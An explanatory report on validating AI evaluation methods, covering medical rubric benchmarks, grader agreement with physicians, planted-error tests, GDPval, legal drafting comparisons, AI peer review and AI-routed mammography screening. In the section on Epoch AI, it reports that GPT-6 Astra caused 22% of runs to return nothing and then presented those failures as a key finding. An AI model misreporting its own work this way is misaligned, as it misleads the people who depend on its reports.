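The ten models that ranked highest overall in InclusionMed had their highest median score on patient communication (69.1) and their lowest on medical calculation (47.0) and safety and ethics (48.8). Their safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. The calculation and communication scores are each based on fewer than 35 conversations, so small differences between models in those two categories mean little.

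A rubric with few criteria can still contain many requirements. *Are We Grading Properly?* examines criteria that combine several requirements, for instance by asking for "all of the following". The grader then has to give a single verdict on several facts, so an answer that gets four out of five right may earn nothing.

### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 against 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes these judgments in detail. In each one, a physician decided whether an answer met one of 34 criteria that many conversations share. Usually two physicians judged each combination of answer and criterion.

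The measure of agreement was macro F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met",

F1 = 2 × (times both give the verdict) / (times the grader gives it + times the physician gives it)

and macro F1 is the average of the two values. Like kappa, it gives little credit for always choosing the commoner verdict. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", and a macro F1 of only 0.44.

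GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to physicians' agreement with one another. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 random examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians. If the grader and the physicians mark the same number of criteria as met, a macro F1 of 0.71 means the grader agrees with a physician on about 79% of all judgments, but on only 55% of the criteria the physician marked as not met, which matter most for finding bad answers.

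A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another can still be wrong as often as they are. Suppose each physician judges 88% of criteria correctly and all errors are independent. Two physicians then agree on 79% of criteria, and a grader that agrees with them equally often is wrong on 12%. A perfect grader would agree with each physician on 88%. A single grader may also repeat the same error on thousands of answers.

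Changing the grader can change the scores even if both graders pass the check against physicians' judgments. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on OpenAI's physician judgments, where it scored 0.698 and the physicians scored 0.672. But when the project graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model's score on the shared criteria was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's published score, while its scores on the full benchmark were higher. Because these differences are in opposite directions, no single correction can remove them, and comparisons are safe only between systems that had the same grader.

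The 34 shared criteria are also a tiny part of the benchmark, and most of the others apply to only one conversation. In *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese version, two physicians graded one answer per case on all of that case's criteria. Their F1 was 0.756, but their scores for a case differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points.

### ClinConsensus and MedHELM

ClinConsensus provides a much larger check on case-specific criteria. It has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Two separate groups of physicians marked 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, who are still training in a specialty. The other had 45, mostly attending physicians, who have finished their training. Macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across the models.

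GPT-5.1, the main grader, reached an F1 of 0.78 against the first group of physicians and 0.74 against the second, so it agreed with physicians about as well as the two groups agreed with each other. But it marked only 37% of criteria as met, compared with 51% and 54% for the physicians. A team relying on the F1 values would not have noticed that the grader was understating scores by about 15 points. Rankings were less affected, and GPT-5.1 and a second grader shared four of their top five models.

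That second grader was Qwen3-8B, a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on physicians' verdicts. It scored 0.84 and 0.81 against the two groups, higher than the groups scored against each other. Its training data included none of the 11 models' answers, but it appears to have included other models' answers to the same 250 cases. The grader could do worse on new cases with unfamiliar criteria.

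Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases themselves. Other physicians marked their answers, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 models met between 40% and 52% across the whole benchmark, even with the strict grader. An answer scores higher for covering more points, and ClinConsensus gives every criterion the same weight, however dangerous an error would be. The results therefore don't show that the models give safer advice than physicians.

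*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses broader criteria. The benchmark covers 121 kinds of medical task, and a jury of three models rates free-text answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the same outputs. The jury's intraclass correlation with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The version published in *Nature Medicine*, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), repeats both figures and presents the result as a validation of the jury.

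That is weak evidence for replacing clinicians. The 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury scored higher than clinicians on answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) but lower on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46). BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a text is to a reference answer, reached 0.44, so it also scored higher than the clinicians even though it doesn't assess medical content.

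The comparison also favours the jury because the researchers measured its agreement with the clinicians' average, which is less noisy than one clinician's ratings and so easier to match. They compared individual clinicians only with each other. If two clinicians rated each output, their agreement of 0.43 implies that a third clinician's agreement with their average would be about 0.50, slightly higher than the jury's.

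Model juries seem to do better on narrower questions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had ten models decide whether a clinical summary contained particular facts. Their kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Checking whether a summary mentions a penicillin allergy takes much less clinical judgment than rating its accuracy from 1 to 5.

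### Why physicians disagree

In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of answer-criterion pairs. To find out why, Borgohain and Mariathas first split the variance in the met/not-met verdicts by source. Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case or random.

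The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between good and bad answers, because the analysis has no separate term for the answer. A rough calculation can separate the two. For yes/no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree, and that chance is about 22%. Disagreement about particular answers then makes up about 59 of the 82 percentage points, and real differences in quality about 23.

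Differences between physicians account for so little of the variance that replacing the strict or lenient ones would help little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven outliers, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Adding physicians to each case could help more, depending on why they disagree. Extra votes average out the inconsistency if the same physician might give a different verdict next week, but if physicians hold settled, different views, a majority vote only shows which view is more common. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

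Rewriting criteria also has limited potential to reduce disagreement. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether answers passed, but only 4% to 7% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more subjective wording. Medical specialty made little difference.

Missing context was more strongly associated with disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by whether they left out information or were ambiguously worded, and whether the medical question was uncertain. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing or ambiguous information and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Physicians may find it easy to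 agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is unclear.

Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise that these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so they are a poor guide to which individual cases will produce it. The possible reduction in disagreement across a whole benchmark is larger. About 40% of the labelled cases had missing or ambiguous information. If supplying it lowered their disagreement rate to 13.2%, the overall rate would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, or by nearly a third. This estimate is optimistic because cases with missing information may be harder in other ways.

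Some HealthBench conversations leave out information to test whether the system asks for it, so adding that information would remove the test. For those conversations, the criterion could instead name the facts the system should ask about, and physicians would no longer have to decide for themselves which missing facts matter.

### Planting errors in good answers

Agreement with physicians shows how well a grader applies the criteria, but the criteria may not cover the errors that matter. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in answers and checking whether the scores fell.

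The researchers started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, another benchmark that uses rubrics. A second model inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 kinds of error included a wrong dose, a missed contraindication and an invented study. Automatic checks rejected versions with unwanted edits or with errors that could not plausibly affect care. The researchers then graded the original and altered answers using each benchmark's usual method.

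Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs. Most disagreements concerned four kinds of error, such as overconfidence, that can mislead a patient without changing the treatment.

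On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie, in which the planted error did not change the score. Farrow and colleagues measured discrimination as the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, plus half the ties. A rubric that always penalised the error would score 1, and one no better than chance would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, so the original answer scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered one. HealthBench Professional scored close to chance, probably in part because it has so few criteria per conversation.

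Some of the planted errors may have been too minor to deserve a lower score. But even if a fifth were harmless and contributed nothing to the result, discrimination on the rest would be only about 0.62.

The original answer usually scored higher for only three of the 13 kinds of error. Rubrics often covered treatment errors and under-triage, which means telling someone with an urgent problem to wait. Wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood-pressure target, were among the errors they detected worst, even though the reviewers agreed that these could change a patient's care. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can predict that a system might fail to send the patient to hospital, but can't list every number it might get wrong.

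Ties were still the most common result on HealthBench with two other models as graders. Including criteria that state specific facts made more difference than changing the grader. In a separate test with pairs of correct and false medical answers, removing those criteria raised the share of ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each kind of error on their list. These criteria caught 91% of invented evidence, 86% of needless emergency referrals and 62% of treatment errors in a HealthBench sample. But the grader also marked real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended, and in practice a team wouldn't know in advance which kinds of error to list.

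The second remedy was to break each answer into claims and search for evidence on each one. The researchers tried it on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. The system picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 89% of pairs and found it unsupported in 88% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, so a team that sent every flagged answer to a clinician would send more than half of the originals. Some of the claims flagged in the originals may have been wrong, since nobody had verified those answers.

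The study used only 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 questions and did not list every possible error. Planted errors may also differ from the ones systems make on their own, so the results don't show how many real errors a benchmark misses.

Agnoli and colleagues found a similar weakness with errors that arose naturally. They sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI summaries at the top of the search results. 93% of the summaries passed a general criterion that the answer contain no factually incorrect information. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of those summaries made at least one such claim, as did 28% of the ones that had passed the general check. A general instruction to look for errors is therefore a poor substitute for criteria that name the errors a rubric's author predicted.

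### What the fixed cost buys

The fixed cost can be large. Zheng and colleagues report that each ClinConsensus case and its criteria took about 8 to 16 physician-hours to write and another 2 to 4 to review, for a total of 35,000 to 40,000 hours over 2,500 cases. They put the total cost at around 1.6 million yuan (about $230,000), or roughly $6 an hour. At the $150 an hour used in earlier examples, the same hours would cost $5 million to $6 million.

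This is cheaper than fresh reviews only if a team reuses the rubrics enough times. If a fresh review costs $15, a $29.50 rubric, as in the clinician study described earlier, pays for itself by the second system tested. A ClinConsensus case would need about 150 tests to break even at US rates, although that figure also includes the hours spent writing the case.

The same rubrics can be used to grade many models. *InclusionMed* tested 22 models on HealthBench Professional and graded eight answers per question, or 92,400 answers. Grading these at six minutes each would have taken clinicians about 9,200 hours and cost $1.4 million. By comparison, the MedHELM jury cost at most $960 per model. Other researchers can also use the rubrics. Agnoli and colleagues, who had no clinical training, could apply more than 41,000 physician-written criteria to a product the physicians had never seen.

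A fixed rubric therefore works well for checking whether a new version of a system has started to make a known mistake. If version 4 warned lithium patients about ibuprofen and version 5 doesn't, the test will probably show a lower score within hours, before any clinician has to read anything.

Clinicians still need to read real outputs to find mistakes nobody predicted. A hospital's patients may also ask different questions from those in a benchmark. In InclusionMed's five benchmarks, 318 of the 338 tasks with an identifiable country were set in the United States.

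The clinicians should read a random sample of the system's answers without seeing the rubric scores, and record every error that could change a patient's care. The team can then check how many of those errors lowered the score. It can also plant wrong doses and thresholds in some good answers, as Farrow and colleagues did, to see which errors the rubrics miss.

When the clinicians find a new kind of error, they can write a criterion for it. If the team has stored answers from earlier versions of the system, a model can regrade them against the new criterion, and the team will learn how long the system has been making that error.

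## Expert grading of long professional work: GDPval and legal drafting

A doctor can judge a short answer about ibuprofen in a few minutes, but an accountant may need an hour to check a financial model, or an engineer a set of drawings. When each judgment takes that long, a team can get only a few hundred, so it has to plan more carefully how to collect them.

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on long professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the expert would deliver, such as a slide deck, a legal memo or a design file. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

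Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, before any system attempted it, for a total of about 6,600 reviews. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation then checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could do it with the information supplied. A third reviewer worked with the task's author until the task was good enough.

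For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has released publicly, other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI's work with the human expert's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the paper, matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because graders could sometimes guess the author from the style; for instance, Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

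### What the comparisons cost

At $100 an hour, three one-hour comparisons on each of the 220 tasks would cost $66,000 per system. For the published results, the researchers ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At the same rate, these would cost $198,000 per model and nearly $1.4 million for all seven.

Three comparisons per task is about right for testing one system. Experts disagreed with one another on 29% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, the variance within an output is half that rate, or 0.146. If the system wins half the time, the total variance is 0.25, which leaves 0.104 between outputs. When a task takes seven hours of expert time to create and a comparison takes one, the earlier formula for the best number of ratings per output gives √(7 × 0.146/0.104), or about three. With 220 tasks, the margin of error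 is then about five percentage points. But if the creation time is split across seven systems tested on the same tasks, the best number falls to about one, and the team would learn more from extra tasks than from extra comparisons.

A win rate also gives little information about dangerous mistakes. When GPT-5's work lost to the human's, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate how bad it was. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis, and another 26% were "bad". In 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work to the human's. If a system loses half its comparisons and 3% of those losses are catastrophic, then 1.5% of all its work is catastrophic, or about three of the 220 tasks. Another system with the same win rate could make several times as many catastrophic mistakes.

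### The automated grader

OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time (a tie against a win counts as half an agreement). Random grading would give about 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin.

Patwardhan and colleagues offer the automated grader as a cheaper proxy for expert grading but still recommend experts. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, for example because it had no internet access or struggled with sounds other than speech. The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which the paper links to models' tendency to favour their own answers. Experts also agreed less with one another about stronger models, whose work is harder to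 tell apart from a professional's. A grader that passes validation on one system may therefore do worse on its successor.

OpenAI again used expert judges when it reported GDPval results for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, uses a model instead of experts to make the comparisons in its version, GDPval-AA. GDPval-AA scores are not interchangeable with OpenAI's.

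### Rubrics against side-by-side comparison

GDPval's graders compared whole pieces of work, while HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for a model to apply. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same 30 legal tasks with the same pool of 51 lawyers. The tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included revising an indemnification clause and analysing a deposition transcript.

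To find out which method was more accurate, the researchers needed work of known quality, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write all of it, with instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions, including precision, analytical depth and judgment. It wrote 50 versions at each level for each task. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic. Given two versions from neighbouring levels, GPT-5.4 picked the better one only 67% to 69% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose this difficulty so that the comparisons would not be trivial.

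The lawyers alternated between scoring three pieces of work, one from each level, with an expert-written rubric on one task and comparing three pieces in pairs on the next. The researchers encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on a judgment, or an hour on a task, and most spent far less.

| | Rubric | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Median time | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
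| Better work came out ahead (chance is 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.15 | 0.91 |

The gap looks much larger in the last row because that row pools about 17 judgments for each pair of levels in a task. If judgments are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time when each is right 67% of the time, but only about 64% of the time when each is right 54% of the time. The third row is more relevant to a team that can collect only one judgment per output, and it shows that side-by-side comparison is better but still wrong a third of the time.

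The rubrics did poorly mainly because they often gave the same points to work from different levels, which happened in about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. HealthBench's rubrics produced the same pattern of ties when errors were planted in medical answers. A different set of legal rubrics might have done better.

### How much of the advantage was length

The better work was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer could have scored almost perfectly by always choosing the longer document. To measure how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more judgments. They kept the excellent piece in each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker piece to be longer. The excellent work had won 70.3% of these comparisons before the rewrite and won 43.7% after it.

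The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length, *L*, and a remainder, *Q*. They assumed that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts:

- before the rewrite: 50% + *Q* + *L* = 70.3%
- after the rewrite: 50% + *Q* − *L* = 43.7%

Solving these gives 13.3 points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*, so about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. If length were balanced, the excellent work would win 57% of the time, only slightly more than the rubrics' 54.2%. However, the two figures cover different pairs, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share of the advantage that remains after removing length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

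Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a lawyer who covers more exceptions needs more words. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker work. But the timings suggest that many lawyers skimmed. A person reads about 460 words in 1.9 minutes, and in more than half of the original comparisons the difference in length alone exceeded that. The lawyers had often read one or both documents in an earlier pair, which explains part of their speed. GDPval's graders spent about 30 times as long on each comparison.

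Another weakness of the constructed levels is that all six dimensions rise and fall together. A real memo may be thorough but imprecise, and a lawyer has to decide which matters more. Side-by-side comparison also leaves no record of why one memo won, whereas a rubric shows which points each memo missed. A team could use comparisons to rank drafting tools, with documents of similar length where possible. It should also ask the lawyer whether they would send the better document to a client, because both might be unusable.

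### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of rubric items a model's work meets, using the standard for employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

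In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader who read only the write-up might have accepted that finding. Noticing the mistake required knowing how such experiments go wrong.

For the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

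Such averages come from a small sample. The October round had 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round was about the same size and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average gap would also be about 17 points. The true difference could then be close to zero or twice the measured gap. The October summary doesn't include the number of graders. A harsh grader would lower both models' scores without changing the gap, provided the same person graded both.

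Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. This is sensible for finding remaining weaknesses, but the average then covers only work that models can't yet do. If Epoch keeps removing solved tasks, the score could stay at 65% while models take over more of the job.

### Waiting for a better judge

Waiting for model judges to improve may not spare a team the expense of hiring experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models judge research, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

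With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the original 60% was barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November scores don't prove that newer models judge worse. But the November scores show no improvement, even though the newer models were more capable in other ways.

Under the correction method described earlier, such a judge can replace only a small share of the expert comparisons. When each side of a comparison wins about half the time, a judge that agrees with experts on a share *a* of the pairs has a correlation of 2*a* − 1 with their verdicts. At 60% agreement the correlation is 0.2, so the judge can reduce the number of expert comparisons needed by at most 0.2², or 4%. GDPval's grader, which agrees with experts 66% of the time, could reduce it by about 10%.

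If one expert reviews each sampled output in GDPval, even a judge that always predicted which work most experts would prefer could save no more than 42% of the comparisons. This is tighter than the factor-of-two limit because differences between outputs account for only 0.104 of the total variance of 0.25, and the rest is disagreement among experts. A team with a decision to make this year therefore has little reason to wait for a better judge.

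### AI reviews that beat paid experts

There is also evidence that experts are no longer the best reviewers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 124 academic papers. The 134 human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to help authors improve a draft before submitting it to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

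Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the human reviewers' instructions and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews with authorship hidden, both overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and framing. It compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

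King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the judge and the area. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and no invented sources.

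Because one AI might favor another AI's writing, King and Worthington used a judge from a different company and also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their advantage, including when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length. But rewriting for style can't correct for a bias the two models share about what a good review contains. If both models rate a long list of small corrections above one decisive criticism, GPT-5.5 will favor Claude's review however the human review is worded. The editors' choices are better evidence on this point, but they consist of only 30 judgments from three people. If those judgments are treated as independent, they are compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%.

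The bioinformatician Heng Li also objects to the editors' part of the study. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that editors who haven't read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't judge the scientific depth of a review. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects and that few of the papers were qualitative. He also criticises the study for using AI-generated criteria without comparing them with human ones, but acknowledges that it included many careful checks.

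Quality scores can be too high for AI reviews that are fluent but generic or poorly grounded in the paper, so King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. In another check, GPT-5.5 received the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. These checks make it unlikely that the AI won with fluent but baseless reviews. They are weaker evidence that it found the most important problem in each paper, because a review can be free of errors and still miss a fatal flaw.

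Authors know their papers well, and their verdicts on AI reviews are mixed. Li describes a study in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. At AAAI-26, an AI conference, nearly 23,000 papers received an AI review alongside the human ones, and authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories. But they said the AI's main faults were weak big-picture judgment, nitpicking and verbosity. Authors have their own bias, since they may prefer whichever review asks for less work.

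The complaint about big-picture judgment may explain why AI reviews can win so easily even though models do so badly on *TASTE*. Reviewing a draft rewards finding many specific problems, whereas choosing between research proposals requires one overall judgment of which is more promising. The two studies also use experts differently. *TASTE* treats the experts' choices as correct, so a model with better judgment would lose points where it disagreed with them, while King and Worthington test the experts' own work.

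### When the work is better than the grader's

If an AI is more accurate than the people grading it, treating their ratings as correct makes it look worse than it is. Suppose the AI reaches the right verdict in 90% of cases and an expert in 80%, with independent errors. They agree in 74% of cases (both right in 72%, both wrong in 2%). A team that treats the expert's verdicts as correct would record a failure rate of 26% when the true rate is 10%. The expert is wrong in 18 of every 26 disagreements.

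If the expert were right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, they would also agree in 74% of cases. The agreement figure therefore can't show which of them is better.

The team can find out by investigating a random sample of the disagreements. Adjudicators would see both arguments without knowing which came from the AI, and check them against the sources. This works because checking an argument is often easier than producing it. A lawyer who overlooked a precedent can confirm within minutes that it exists and applies. Investigating fifty disagreements for an hour each would cost $5,000 at GDPval's illustrative rate, and would usually be enough to distinguish an AI that is right in 69% of them from one that is right in 31%. As with the trainees, the adjudicators should also check some cases of agreement.

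Sources can't settle every disagreement. If a client wants a short, cautious memo even though a longer one would cover more risks, the team needs to measure that preference. Sources also can't show whether a reviewer's advice will improve a paper. King and Worthington did not measure this, but an experiment could randomly give authors either the human or the AI review, let them revise, and have specialists who know nothing about the reviews compare each revised paper with the original.

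## Sending people the risky or uncertain cases: mammography and model judges that escalate

Experts' time is more useful when spent on the cases most likely to need them. Routing means using an inexpensive score to decide how much human attention each case gets. The score can measure risk, which is how likely the case is to be bad, or confidence, which is a model's estimate of how likely its own verdict is to be correct.

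The best test of routing comes from breast screening. Its evidence about how to allocate readers when almost every case is fine but a missed problem does serious harm also applies to evaluating AI. The results don't show how well anyone can rate a chatbot's answers, because people and AI in breast screening judge images of patients, not the outputs of another AI system.

### One radiologist or two

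European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported or standard screening.

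In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7% of the total. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

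*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, or 6.4 per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 7.1), and 262 in the control group, or 5.0 per 1,000 (4.4 to 5.6). False alarms were almost equal, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings over the whole trial, close to the 44.3% reported in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023).

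Interval cancers are a better check on whether screening has improved than the number of cancers found at screening. A higher number doesn't prove improvement, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient and the count leaves out every cancer that the readers missed. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening, usually because the patient has symptoms, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on what the radiologist or the AI concluded. Some interval cancers are not reading errors. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that a cancer may grow quickly or be invisible on a mammogram. Random assignment should spread those cases evenly between the groups.

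Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the trial's final results:

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
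| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced the rate. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% as a reduction that the AI caused. The trial does establish that AI-supported screening was not much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just below that.

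The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that screening with AI found years before they would have caused symptoms, or that would never have caused any. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and detection of the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers did not rise, which favours early detection as the explanation. Later screening rounds should give a clearer answer.

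### Separating the routing from the AI's marks

Besides setting the number of readers, the AI gave radiologists a risk score that they could see from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images once and then turned on marks that showed suspicious areas. They also had instructions to call back women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Routing alone can't explain the extra cancers detected, because it removed the second reader from most examinations and gave no examination more readers than in the control group. The increase must have come from the scores and marks, or from chance.

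Routing limited the harm from using fewer readers. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Removing the second reader from a random 92% of the AI group would therefore have left about 21 cancers undetected. But examinations with scores of 1 to 9 contained only 15% of the cancers found in the interim analysis. If the extra cancers a second reader finds are distributed the same way, removing that reader from those examinations left only three or four undetected. The true number could be higher, because subtle cancers may get low scores and also be the ones a second reader most helps to find.

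The cancers were spread unevenly in the interim results. The reading times below assume 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues do.

| AI risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | about 33 minutes |

A programme short of radiologists might want to leave the first group unread. The trial provides no direct evidence that this is safe, because a radiologist read every mammogram and only the second reading depended on the score. Many routing schemes for model judges go further than the trial and send no low-risk cases to a human.

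*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. Examinations with high AI scores went to a meeting of radiologists even if no reader had flagged them. Hernström and colleagues report that there and in a similar Hungarian study, a single reader plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than two readers, compared with 29% more in MASAI. The gap suggests that showing radiologists the scores and marks matters, but the studies also used different software and designs. A trial could separate the effects of routing and marks by adding one group with routing but no marks and another with marks but no routing.

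Seeing the AI's opinion can also bias a reader, as in the mammography experiment described earlier. The MASAI researchers wanted some bias because they hoped it would make radiologists more alert with high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. The results show no serious harm from this, though Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time.

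The AI's high risk scores were useful for choosing which scans needed a close look, but radiologists still needed to decide whom to call back. In the interim analysis, the AI put 490 women in its highest-risk group. Radiologists called back only 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. Calling back all 490 automatically would have raised the number of false alarms in this group from 53 to 354.

### How "Trust or Escalate" works

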